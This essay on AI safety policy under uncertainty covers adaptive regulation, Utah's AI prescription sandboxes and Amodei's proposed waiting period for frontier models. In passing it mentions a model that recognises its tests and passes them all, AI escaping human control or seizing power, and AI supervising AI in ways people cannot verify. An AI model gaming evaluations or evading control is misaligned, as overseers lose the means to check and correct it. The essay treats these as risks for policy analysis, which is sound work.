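Many of the civil society groups want stricter rules on AI, but their proposals may not help, even if the groups cite plenty of evidence. People who try to influence AI policy for safety's sake often face sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether an action does more good than harm. An official who expects a law to prevent between ten and a hundred accidents is uncertain about the size of its effect. If the law might also cause accidents, for example by driving development into secrecy, the official may be uncertain about its sign.

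Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the AI safety movement has not taken this seriously enough. Ngo (2025) argues in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* that the movement began to affect the whole world around the time ChatGPT launched, so it now needs different habits. A person starting a company can aim for the largest possible success because the worst likely outcome is bankruptcy, whereas shaping a law can do as much damage as good.

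Ngo lists several harms the movement could cause:

- It could speed up AI development.
- By blocking open models, it could slow research into how models work inside.
- By centralising control over AI, it could make it easier for a person or an AI system to seize power.
- Badly designed rules could stop companies from using new safety techniques.
- Heavy paperwork could keep start-ups from forming, which Ngo thinks may already be happening in Europe.

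The first may have happened too, since worry about who would build AI first helped produce OpenAI. Researchers could study the effect on European start-ups with ordinary economic methods, but they could hardly test the claim about seizing power in time for the result to matter.

Ngo's main historical example is environmentalism, which he says caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He asked his audience to take his claims at about 80 per cent strength, but this one deserves less. One reply pointed out that the companies selling oil, gas and coal were already causing climate change. It is still plausible that opposition to nuclear power made the problem worse, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning a lot of coal. Ngo also credits environmentalists with directing money to solar power when it was needed. After half a century, the movement's net effect on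 the climate is still hard to determine, and that difficulty supports his warning better than his claim about environmentalism does.

Ngo's remedy is to think better about politics and society, starting from first principles and drawing on history. In his model, technology is greatly increasing what talented people can achieve, and bureaucracy is growing everywhere. People who fear the first trend worry that a few terrorists or companies could do enormous damage with AI, so they want central control. People who fear the second worry that whoever controls AI will control everyone else, so they want AI spread widely. He thinks both groups have a point, and that AI regulation needs checks and balances like those in a constitution.

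The model helps explain why people who all worry about AI want opposite policies, but its factual basis is shakier. Ngo blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth. A commenter replied that from 2000 to 2022 the American economy had grown by 55 per cent and the EU's by 35, while their populations had grown by about 20 and 5 per cent. Growth per person was therefore about the same, since 1.55 ÷ 1.20 and 1.35 ÷ 1.05 both come to about 1.29. Another commenter then cited studies in which European productivity had fallen behind, but sources disagree about how productive Germany was in the 1990s. Ngo had told his audience not to believe the model but to come up with something better, and to do that they will first have to agree on what happened to these economies.

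### Would a better theory remove the doubt?

A critic suggested to Ngo that politics is chaotic, and that no amount of research on strategy would show whether past work on AI safety had helped. Ngo, who is more optimistic, answered that the motion of the planets also looked arbitrary until people understood Kepler's laws. The critic replied that some things really are chaotic, though it is unclear how chaotic politics is.

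Weather is a better comparison for politics than the planets are. Planets are a convenient example because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, as Popper pointed out, and because they don't change course when astronomers publish. Knowing the equations that govern the air has helped meteorologists improve their forecasts for decades. It has also shown them why they can't say much about the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead: small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. A good theory of politics might likewise improve predictions and show their limits, while leaving unknown whether many actions would help or do harm.

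Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, thinks it would. In 2026 Ngo asked whether a theory of politics about as good as 20th-century economics would tell people how to found an AI safety movement that does good. DiGiovanni said no. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who wants to benefit everyone equally, including everyone who will ever live, has to consider how an action affects the far future.
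2. Nobody gets feedback from the far future, and very advanced AI would create conditions unlike any in the historical record.
3. In the past, people have often discovered a new consideration that reversed their view of whether an action was good.
4. So it would be arbitrary to say that founding such a movement is better than not founding it, worse, or exactly as good.

DiGiovanni calls this condition cluelessness. A weak reason is better than none only if we know which way it points. Averaging many readings can correct for a wobbling compass needle, but it won't help a hiker who doesn't know which end points north.

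Suppose founding a movement would make the future either 100 units better or 100 units worse. If the chance of "better" is 51 per cent, the expected gain is (0.51 × 100) − (0.49 × 100) = 2, so the movement is worth founding. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can justify 51 per cent over 49. If every figure from 40 to 60 per cent is equally defensible, the expected gain lies anywhere between −20 and +20, and the calculation doesn't show whether to act. Many decision theorists would still insist on settling on one figure, and for them even a tiny expected gain justifies acting. Research on AI policy cannot resolve that dispute, which is about what a probability is.

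The third step is the easiest to check. A critic asked DiGiovanni for a clear case in which people had been confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against beef. If people who give up beef eat chicken instead, many more animals suffer, because one cow provides as much meat as a great many chickens. The critic answered that animal advocates had discussed this since at least 2007, so anyone who overlooked it had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni replied that people may know that a plan could backfire without seeing how. Even so, the example supports Ngo's position more than DiGiovanni's, because more careful study can correct a misjudged risk.

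Economics is a modest standard for a theory of politics, since 20th-century economists could not keep the Phillips curve reliable for a decade. At its best, economics supports conditional predictions over a few years, such as how a price ceiling affects supply. A theory of politics that good would be very useful to someone drafting an AI law, but DiGiovanni is right that it would be almost no help in predicting the far future. Even for this century, forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not show whose long-run forecasts to believe.

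### Acting without a full model

Ngo's other answer is that people don't need a model of the whole future to act sensibly. Someone disgusted by rotten food does well to avoid it, even if they know nothing about evolution. Ngo thinks people can likewise trust their instincts for honesty and cooperation, because these help groups avoid pointless conflict. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an essay Ngo mentions as his own, applies this to policy. It warns that trying to control other people tends to backfire, which makes the would-be controllers more worried and more controlling. It advises them to make contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

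DiGiovanni objected that cooperative instincts developed in small groups whose members soon found out whether cooperation was working, so there is little reason to expect these instincts to improve a future full of superhuman machines. Ngo replied that the safety movement is like an adolescent, and that what it learns from its mistakes may come to matter more than the mistakes themselves. DiGiovanni answered that the damage might just as easily matter more.

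People can learn from experience only if they can tell whether what they are doing is working. *Playing in the dark* cites the young analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon in the 1960s. They managed the Vietnam War by what they could count, such as casualties and kill ratios, and those figures improved while the United States lost. A safety movement that judged its success by the number of bills it had passed could make the same mistake.

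Honesty is easier to defend than instinct. Regulators depend on what safety researchers tell them, and a group that exaggerates a danger will usually lose their trust within a few years, so there is feedback of the kind DiGiovanni asks for. But a commitment to honesty doesn't settle many decisions, such as whether to publish a truthful warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful. The warning may frighten a legislator and also attract an investor. Another commenter on Ngo's talk similarly said of his call for virtue that a great deal depends on which virtues he means.

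Responding to DiGiovanni, Sarah Weiler suggests looking to political theory, the study of how people should live together and what institutions they need. DiGiovanni accepts that people can act sensibly where they have some grasp of the mechanisms and some record of success. Weiler thinks that questions about communities may meet both conditions. For example, a society whose members respect one another is probably quicker to notice and stop an atrocity. People can compare such judgements with history, argue about them and revise them. Weiler presents this as a direction to explore and accepts that it means giving up any claim to political neutrality.

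This argument has some merit. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because, he argued, governments facing voters and newspapers have to respond to hunger. An AI law that protects employees who report dangers to the public relies on a similar mechanism. But political theorists disagree about most of what matters here, including how much power a state should have in an emergency. Political theory also cannot show that a better society now leads to a better far future without relying on the step that DiGiovanni questions.

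### Which cases to learn from

The disagreement between Ngo and DiGiovanni depends partly on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. DiGiovanni considers "founding AI safety movements that succeed at making the far future go better", which has no past cases. Another participant proposed "movements trying to shape transformative technologies". That class would include the campaigns against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

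To use this class fairly, researchers would have to choose its members before looking at the results and include movements that most people have forgotten. They would also have to judge what would have happened without each movement, which is hard even for environmentalism alone. The class is also small. If researchers found twenty such movements and judged that twelve had done more good than harm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 36 to 81 per cent, so they still would not know whether the next movement was more likely to help than to harm.

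It is better to classify the measures a movement proposes than the movement as a whole. Whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reports, product licences and export controls have long records in other industries, and their results appear within years. These cases can still mislead, as when a government copies the form pilots use to report safety problems but not the protection for pilots who report. But researchers can find out which conditions mattered. A campaigner who is unsure whether the whole movement does good can therefore still have strong grounds for backing one measure over another.

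### Does the far future matter to near-term rules?

For most safety rules, uncertainty about the far future should change very little. A government that wants to stop AI agents from attacking its hospitals over the next five years can judge a rule by counting the attacks, without knowing how the rule will affect people in a thousand years. The same is true for some of the largest dangers, since a catastrophe that killed most people now alive would be bad enough to justify a costly law even if nobody gave any weight to later generations.

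DiGiovanni could reply that effects on later generations would still be far larger, and would happen even if officials ignored them. That is true for someone who counts all future people equally. But if nobody can tell whether those effects would be good or bad overall, they give no more reason to reject the rule than to adopt it, and officials can decide based on the effects they can foresee. DiGiovanni doesn't object to people deciding on grounds other than the good of everyone who will ever live, and asks only that they say so.

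Uncertainty about whether a policy will do more good than harm over the next few years is a different problem, and a government cannot ignore it. A licensing law could make licensed companies more careful but also drive smaller rivals out of business, leaving a few firms with the concentrated power that Ngo fears. Officials can watch for this by tracking how many firms apply, how many give up and what share of the market the largest ones hold. If they gave one body permanent control of advanced AI to benefit people in the distant future, they would have no such figures to track, and the case for doing so would rest on a kind of prediction nobody has ever been able to check.

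## How can policy work when its evidence goes out of date?

Officials who track the effects of a licensing law can change the law if the results are bad. An adaptive policy sets out in advance how officials will monitor and revise it. The idea came from people who had given up on predicting society well enough to get a reform right the first time.

### Reform in small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper described how people could improve society without relying on laws of history. A "piecemeal" reformer changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, compares the result with what she expected, and corrects her mistakes. A "utopian" reformer redesigns the whole of society at once. Popper objected that a government that does this cannot tell which change caused which result, and that it has good reason to silence anyone who reports failures because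 its authority depends on the plan.

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* that officials already make policy in small steps and are right to. Textbooks told them to rank their values, list every possible policy and predict all the consequences. Lindblom wrote that nobody in charge of inflation could do that. A sensible official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to choose again soon. She only has to predict the effects of those differences. People with opposite aims can also agree on a step. American liberals voted to extend old-age insurance because they wanted more welfare, and conservatives because they hoped unions would then demand less in private pensions.

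The political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that adjusting policy in small steps works only if present policy is roughly satisfactory and both the problem and the available remedies change slowly. AI meets these conditions poorly, because many governments have hardly any AI policy to adjust and the problem can look different within a year.

Campbell, who formulated Campbell's law, wanted the steps to be proper experiments. His 1969 article *Reforms as Experiments* describes a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. But deaths had gone up and down for years, and 1955 was unusually bad, so they would probably have fallen anyway. Campbell recommended checking longer records, comparing neighbouring states, and choosing at random who gets a new programme first when there isn't enough for everybody.

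Campbell later called a society that did this routinely an "experimenting society", and he saw why few governments would want one. An official who has promised that a reform will work cannot risk an honest evaluation. He advised officials to stress how serious the problem is instead, and to promise to try something else if the first remedy fails. A minister introducing an AI law could follow this advice by announcing the second remedy along with the first.

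### Tools for revising a rule

Staged permission gives a person or product more freedom as their track record grows. Under a graduated driving licence, for example, a teenager first drives with an adult, then alone but not late at night, and then without restrictions. Scott Masten and colleagues found in 2011 that the strongest American schemes were associated with 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12 per cent more among 18-year-olds. One possible reason is that some teenagers waited until they were old enough to skip the stages. An evaluation that covered only 16-year-olds would have missed the increase. For AI, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, recommends that researchers use a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, when they study AI's effects on users' mental health.

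A trigger sets the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a law might require a developer to protect a model's weights better before continuing training if a test shows that the model can help a novice make a weapon. People can agree on this rule more easily before anyone knows which company will have to pay for it. Companies' own safety frameworks contain such triggers, but companies have rewritten them, so a trigger is more dependable if a law sets it and an outsider does the testing.

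Monitoring after release can find harms too rare to show up in a trial. American regulators approved a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, in 1998 after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Doctors then reported cases of a bowel obstruction that affected roughly one vaccinated infant in 10,000, and the maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

Expiry dates force someone to argue for keeping a rule. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) says that AI changes so fast that a lasting regulatory regime is close to impossible, and expiry dates suit such a technology. But a good rule can expire too. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber attacks lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress failed to renew it during a budget dispute. No study had found that the law did harm.

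A regulatory sandbox is an agreement that relaxes a particular rule for one company, for a limited time and on a limited scale, while a regulator watches. It produces evidence about a product that the rule would otherwise have kept off the market.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

These tools help only if staging is the right approach, and officials may have to decide that while experts still disagree about whether a danger exists. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out a method for such cases in 2003, called robust decision-making. It looks for a policy that does tolerably well in many possible futures, whichever is the most likely:

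1. List the candidate policies.
2. Simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. Find out what the futures in which a promising policy fails have in common.
4. Amend the policy to deal with those futures, often by adding a trigger, and test it again.

RAND researchers used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan failed mainly in futures with less rain, less water soaking into the ground and less imported water. The agency could measure all three, so it could start with a cheap plan and add to it if conditions got worse.

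One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best one for the future that arrives. In this invented example, the costs are in billions of dollars and include the harm done and the benefits lost. Strict rules cost more if the danger is not real, because they then block products that would have hurt nobody.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Regret if real | Regret if not | Largest regret |
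|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Staged rules | 35 | 15 | 15 | 15 | **15** |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Staged rules are always close to the best choice, though never the best themselves. But if the harm is irreversible, officials who discover it halfway through the stages can do little about it. Staged rules then lead to a loss of 90 if the danger is real.

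| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Regret if real | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | **40** |
| Staged rules | 90 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 70 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Strict rules now have the smallest maximum regret. They replace staged rules as the better choice on this measure when staged rules would lead to losses above 60 in a future where the danger is real. Officials should therefore ask how much harm would happen before the stages caught it.

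Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret ignores probability, which seems wrong if everyone agrees that the danger is very unlikely, so it helps to check how much the probability matters. In the first table, staged rules have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of danger is between about 19 and 62 per cent, so an official who believes it is 25 per cent and one who believes it is 60 can both vote for them. In the second table, staged rules never have the lowest expected cost. Waiting does if the chance is below a third, and strict rules do if it is above, so the same two officials would want opposite policies.

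### When delay multiplies the damage

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give another reason not to always wait. A complex system has many interacting parts, so a small fault can spread and the system's behaviour is hard to predict from its parts. For example, a power cut can bring down internet equipment, which causes more power cuts. They argue that AI increasingly works like this, since one model may run inside thousands of products and pass its defects on to all of them.

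They compare AI failures with pandemics. Closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for a drastic measure can therefore get weaker as the evidence improves. When harm spreads this way, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions usually just adds up.

For example, suppose a fault in an AI agent may be costing ten companies $10,000 each, and if it is real, the number of victims will double every week. After ten weeks, 10,240 companies would have lost about $102 million in total. Switching off the affected feature costs $1 million a week, or $10 million over ten weeks. Switching it off immediately is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above about 10 per cent. Waiting one more week would double the damage but save only $1 million.

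This reasoning applies only to harms that spread. A bad acne prescription harms one patient and not the next, though a model that made the same mistake with everyone would harm many at once. Kolt and colleagues accept that the case for precaution depends on how closely an AI system connects to other systems. They leave thresholds for particular uses to later work, and until someone does that work, their argument is mostly an analogy.

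Kolt and colleagues also disagree with the advocates of precise triggers. They examined how four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union can change, and found that none specifies what information would prompt a change. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows officials to amend its list of high-risk uses but leaves unclear what they would have to learn first. The researchers think this vagueness may be an advantage, because nobody can anticipate every danger.

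They have a point, but a rule that is easy to change will not necessarily change in response to evidence. President Trump revoked one of the four, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. The revocation followed an election and had little to do with any evidence about whether the order worked. A compromise is to set triggers that require officials to make a decision but don't dictate what they decide. For example, if an agent caused a certain number of serious accidents, officials would have to review the rule within a month and publish their reasons, and stricter limits would apply in the meantime.

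### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has put these tools into practice more fully than most places. Its AI office can relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that each agreement must state which rule it relaxes, how many people may use the product, what safeguards apply and what the company must report. An agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, and the state can extend it twice.

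In the autumn of 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and gels for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, with 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor checks its decisions afterwards, every day. In the third, a doctor checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

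The pilot must meet other conditions besides the number of patients. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time before a pilot like this one moves on, and the system must never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. After a severe reaction or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review everything, so the rule can tighten as well as loosen. The office's timetable has two doctors approving each early prescription, weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third, which differs from the timetable ASCO AI in Oncology reports. The signed agreement decides which applies, so patients who want to know how closely the system is monitored would need to read it.

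The stages include too few patients to reliably detect rare reactions. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, the chance of seeing a case is about 10 per cent among the first 100 patients and 45 per cent among the first 600. This seems acceptable for mild acne treatments because doctors already know the drugs well. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a busy doctor may approve whatever the system suggests. The office could test for this by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the doctors catch. If the company replaces its model, the new version should have to qualify again for the old one's privileges.

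An earlier pilot, which lets the company Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions in Utah, shows how the rules themselves can change. In April 2026 Utah's medical board wrote to the state urging it to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The pilot continued, but the state has since removed two drugs from it and changed the condition for reducing oversight. Doctronic used to need 250 filled prescriptions in total and now needs 250 in each group of drugs, so a long record with blood pressure pills can no longer reduce the checks on other kinds of medicine. It is unclear whether the letter prompted these changes, but the new condition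 is better.

In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to the basic design because human review starts as a constant check and becomes an occasional one. How much this matters depends on the size of the sample. If an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a random 10 per cent sample has only a 41 per cent chance of including any of the five, so the state would often need two or three months to notice, unless a patient complained first. A stricter standard before sampling begins helps. The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion, to reach over 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99 per cent on the next 1,000 before moving to monthly samples.

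Utah is least willing to test uses where a mistake would do great harm or be hard to undo, which fits the lesson of the two tables. The state also cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unresolved whether the system in the Nolla pilot is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Amodei's speed limit

The harms that worry AI developers most are harder to undo than a bad prescription. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models. He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such models first. Parekh (2026) summarises the plan in the newsletter *AI*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally.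 The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both training and release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would also have to show matching gains in safety for models that crossed capability thresholds.

The most unusual part is a waiting period. A model with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones could not be used to help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

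The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He calculates that if AI goes through six more generations before it escapes human control, the waits would postpone disaster by 84 days in total. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors carry on.

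Häggström's figure is generous, as he says himself, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers could continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research go s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs only

delay = w × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model is 25 per cent faster (s = 1.25), a 14-day wait delays progress by about 3 days and a 90-day wait by 18. If it is twice as fast, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule sensibly slows companies most when a new model would speed them up most, but even the longer wait would not slow AI development very much.

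The better argument for the wait is that it gives outsiders time to find problems before the model helps to build its successor. That works only if the tests can find those problems and somebody can extend the wait when they do. Amodei's legislation would give an agency that power, while under the voluntary version Anthropic decides for itself. Ninety days is enough for a replay like the UK institute's but too short for most studies of how people use a model. A model that recognises the tests could also pass them all.

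Companies could also divide one big improvement into several small ones. Four upgrades of 10 per cent each make a model 46 per cent better, though no version may count as "significantly" better than the one before. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

### An adaptive rule that worked

Utah's pilots and Amodei's proposal are too new to have results. The best evidence that an adaptive rule can work on a large scale comes from the chemical industry.

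In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica only two years earlier and were still arguing about its cause. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. It also required experts to review the science at least every four years, and it let governments tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996.

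The revisions mattered more than the original rule. Scientists calculated that ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under the 1987 limits. Instead, it peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since. In the 2022 scientific review, researchers projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Independent measurement also helped catch cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government promised to enforce the ban, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

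AI regulators would struggle to reproduce several of the conditions the Montreal Protocol worked under. Few companies made CFCs, and the biggest ones were developing substitutes. Anyone can sample the air, whereas the evidence about AI is mostly on companies' own computers. CFCs also stayed the same between reviews. Reviewing the evidence every four years would be far too slow for AI, but it would still be useful to keep a stable goal and adjust the limits, as the treaty does.

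### Objections to learning as you go

Even yearly reviews may be too slow, since the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Studies can also be slow, as METR's developer trials showed.

Triggers partly solve this because they respond to events, not the calendar. Utah can put doctors back in charge after a serious reaction without waiting for a new study. Kolt and colleagues suggest that human checking may be too slow for systems used on a huge scale, and that regulators will therefore need automated checks. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to supervise AI, people may struggle to verify that the supervision works. Triggers also don't help with harms that take years to appear,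 such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise. To detect those harms, a government can randomly choose some hospitals or schools to go without the technology for a few years, as a comparison.

A more serious objection is that society may not survive its first error, and Popper's reformer has to survive her mistakes to learn from them. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of just slowing down.

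A government can still learn from simulations and near misses, and it can put its strictest rules at the step nobody can undo. For a model that might be dangerous in the wrong hands, that step is publishing the weights. Offering the model through the company's own servers first keeps the decision reversible for longer. Häggström's objection still stands if training itself is the dangerous step, because a test on a finished model would come too late. The power to block training would help in that case, but only if earlier models gave some warning. Someone who expects no warning should prefer strict rules, as in the second table, but people still disagree about how likely it is that there would be no warning.

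Companies can also game scheduled revisions. When Britain privatised its water companies, regulators capped their prices and reset the caps every few years based on the companies' costs. A company that found a saving just before a review would soon lose it to lower prices, so it did better to wait until afterwards. In 1999 the regulator responded by letting companies keep each saving for five years, whenever they made it. An AI company facing a review of its safety duties could hold back a worrying test result until the review was over. Random inspection dates would make this riskier, and a duty to report results within days would make it illegal. Some gaming would remain, because Goodhart's law applies to the conditions for revising a rule as much as to the rule itself.

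Finally, frequent change is expensive. Companies have to retrain staff and redesign products, and small ones have fewer people to do it. How often to revise depends on how fast a rule gets worse. Suppose each revision costs the industry C, and an outdated rule does extra harm that grows by a every month until the next revision. If officials revise every T months, the average monthly cost is

C/T + aT/2,

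which is lowest when T = √(2C/a). If a revision costs $18 million and the harm grows by $1 million a month, they should revise every six months. If the technology starts changing four times as fast, the best interval only halves, to three months.

Officials can also make revisions cheaper for companies. Adjusting to a new number in a familiar test costs a company much less than adjusting to a new kind of duty, and less still if the law already states how and when the number may change. Lucas thought people's reactions are easier to predict when a government announces a rule and keeps to it, and the same should be true of a rule about revising rules. But some changes are too urgent to wait for the timetable. A company that has just learned its model can help someone build a weapon should not get three months' notice before it has to act.
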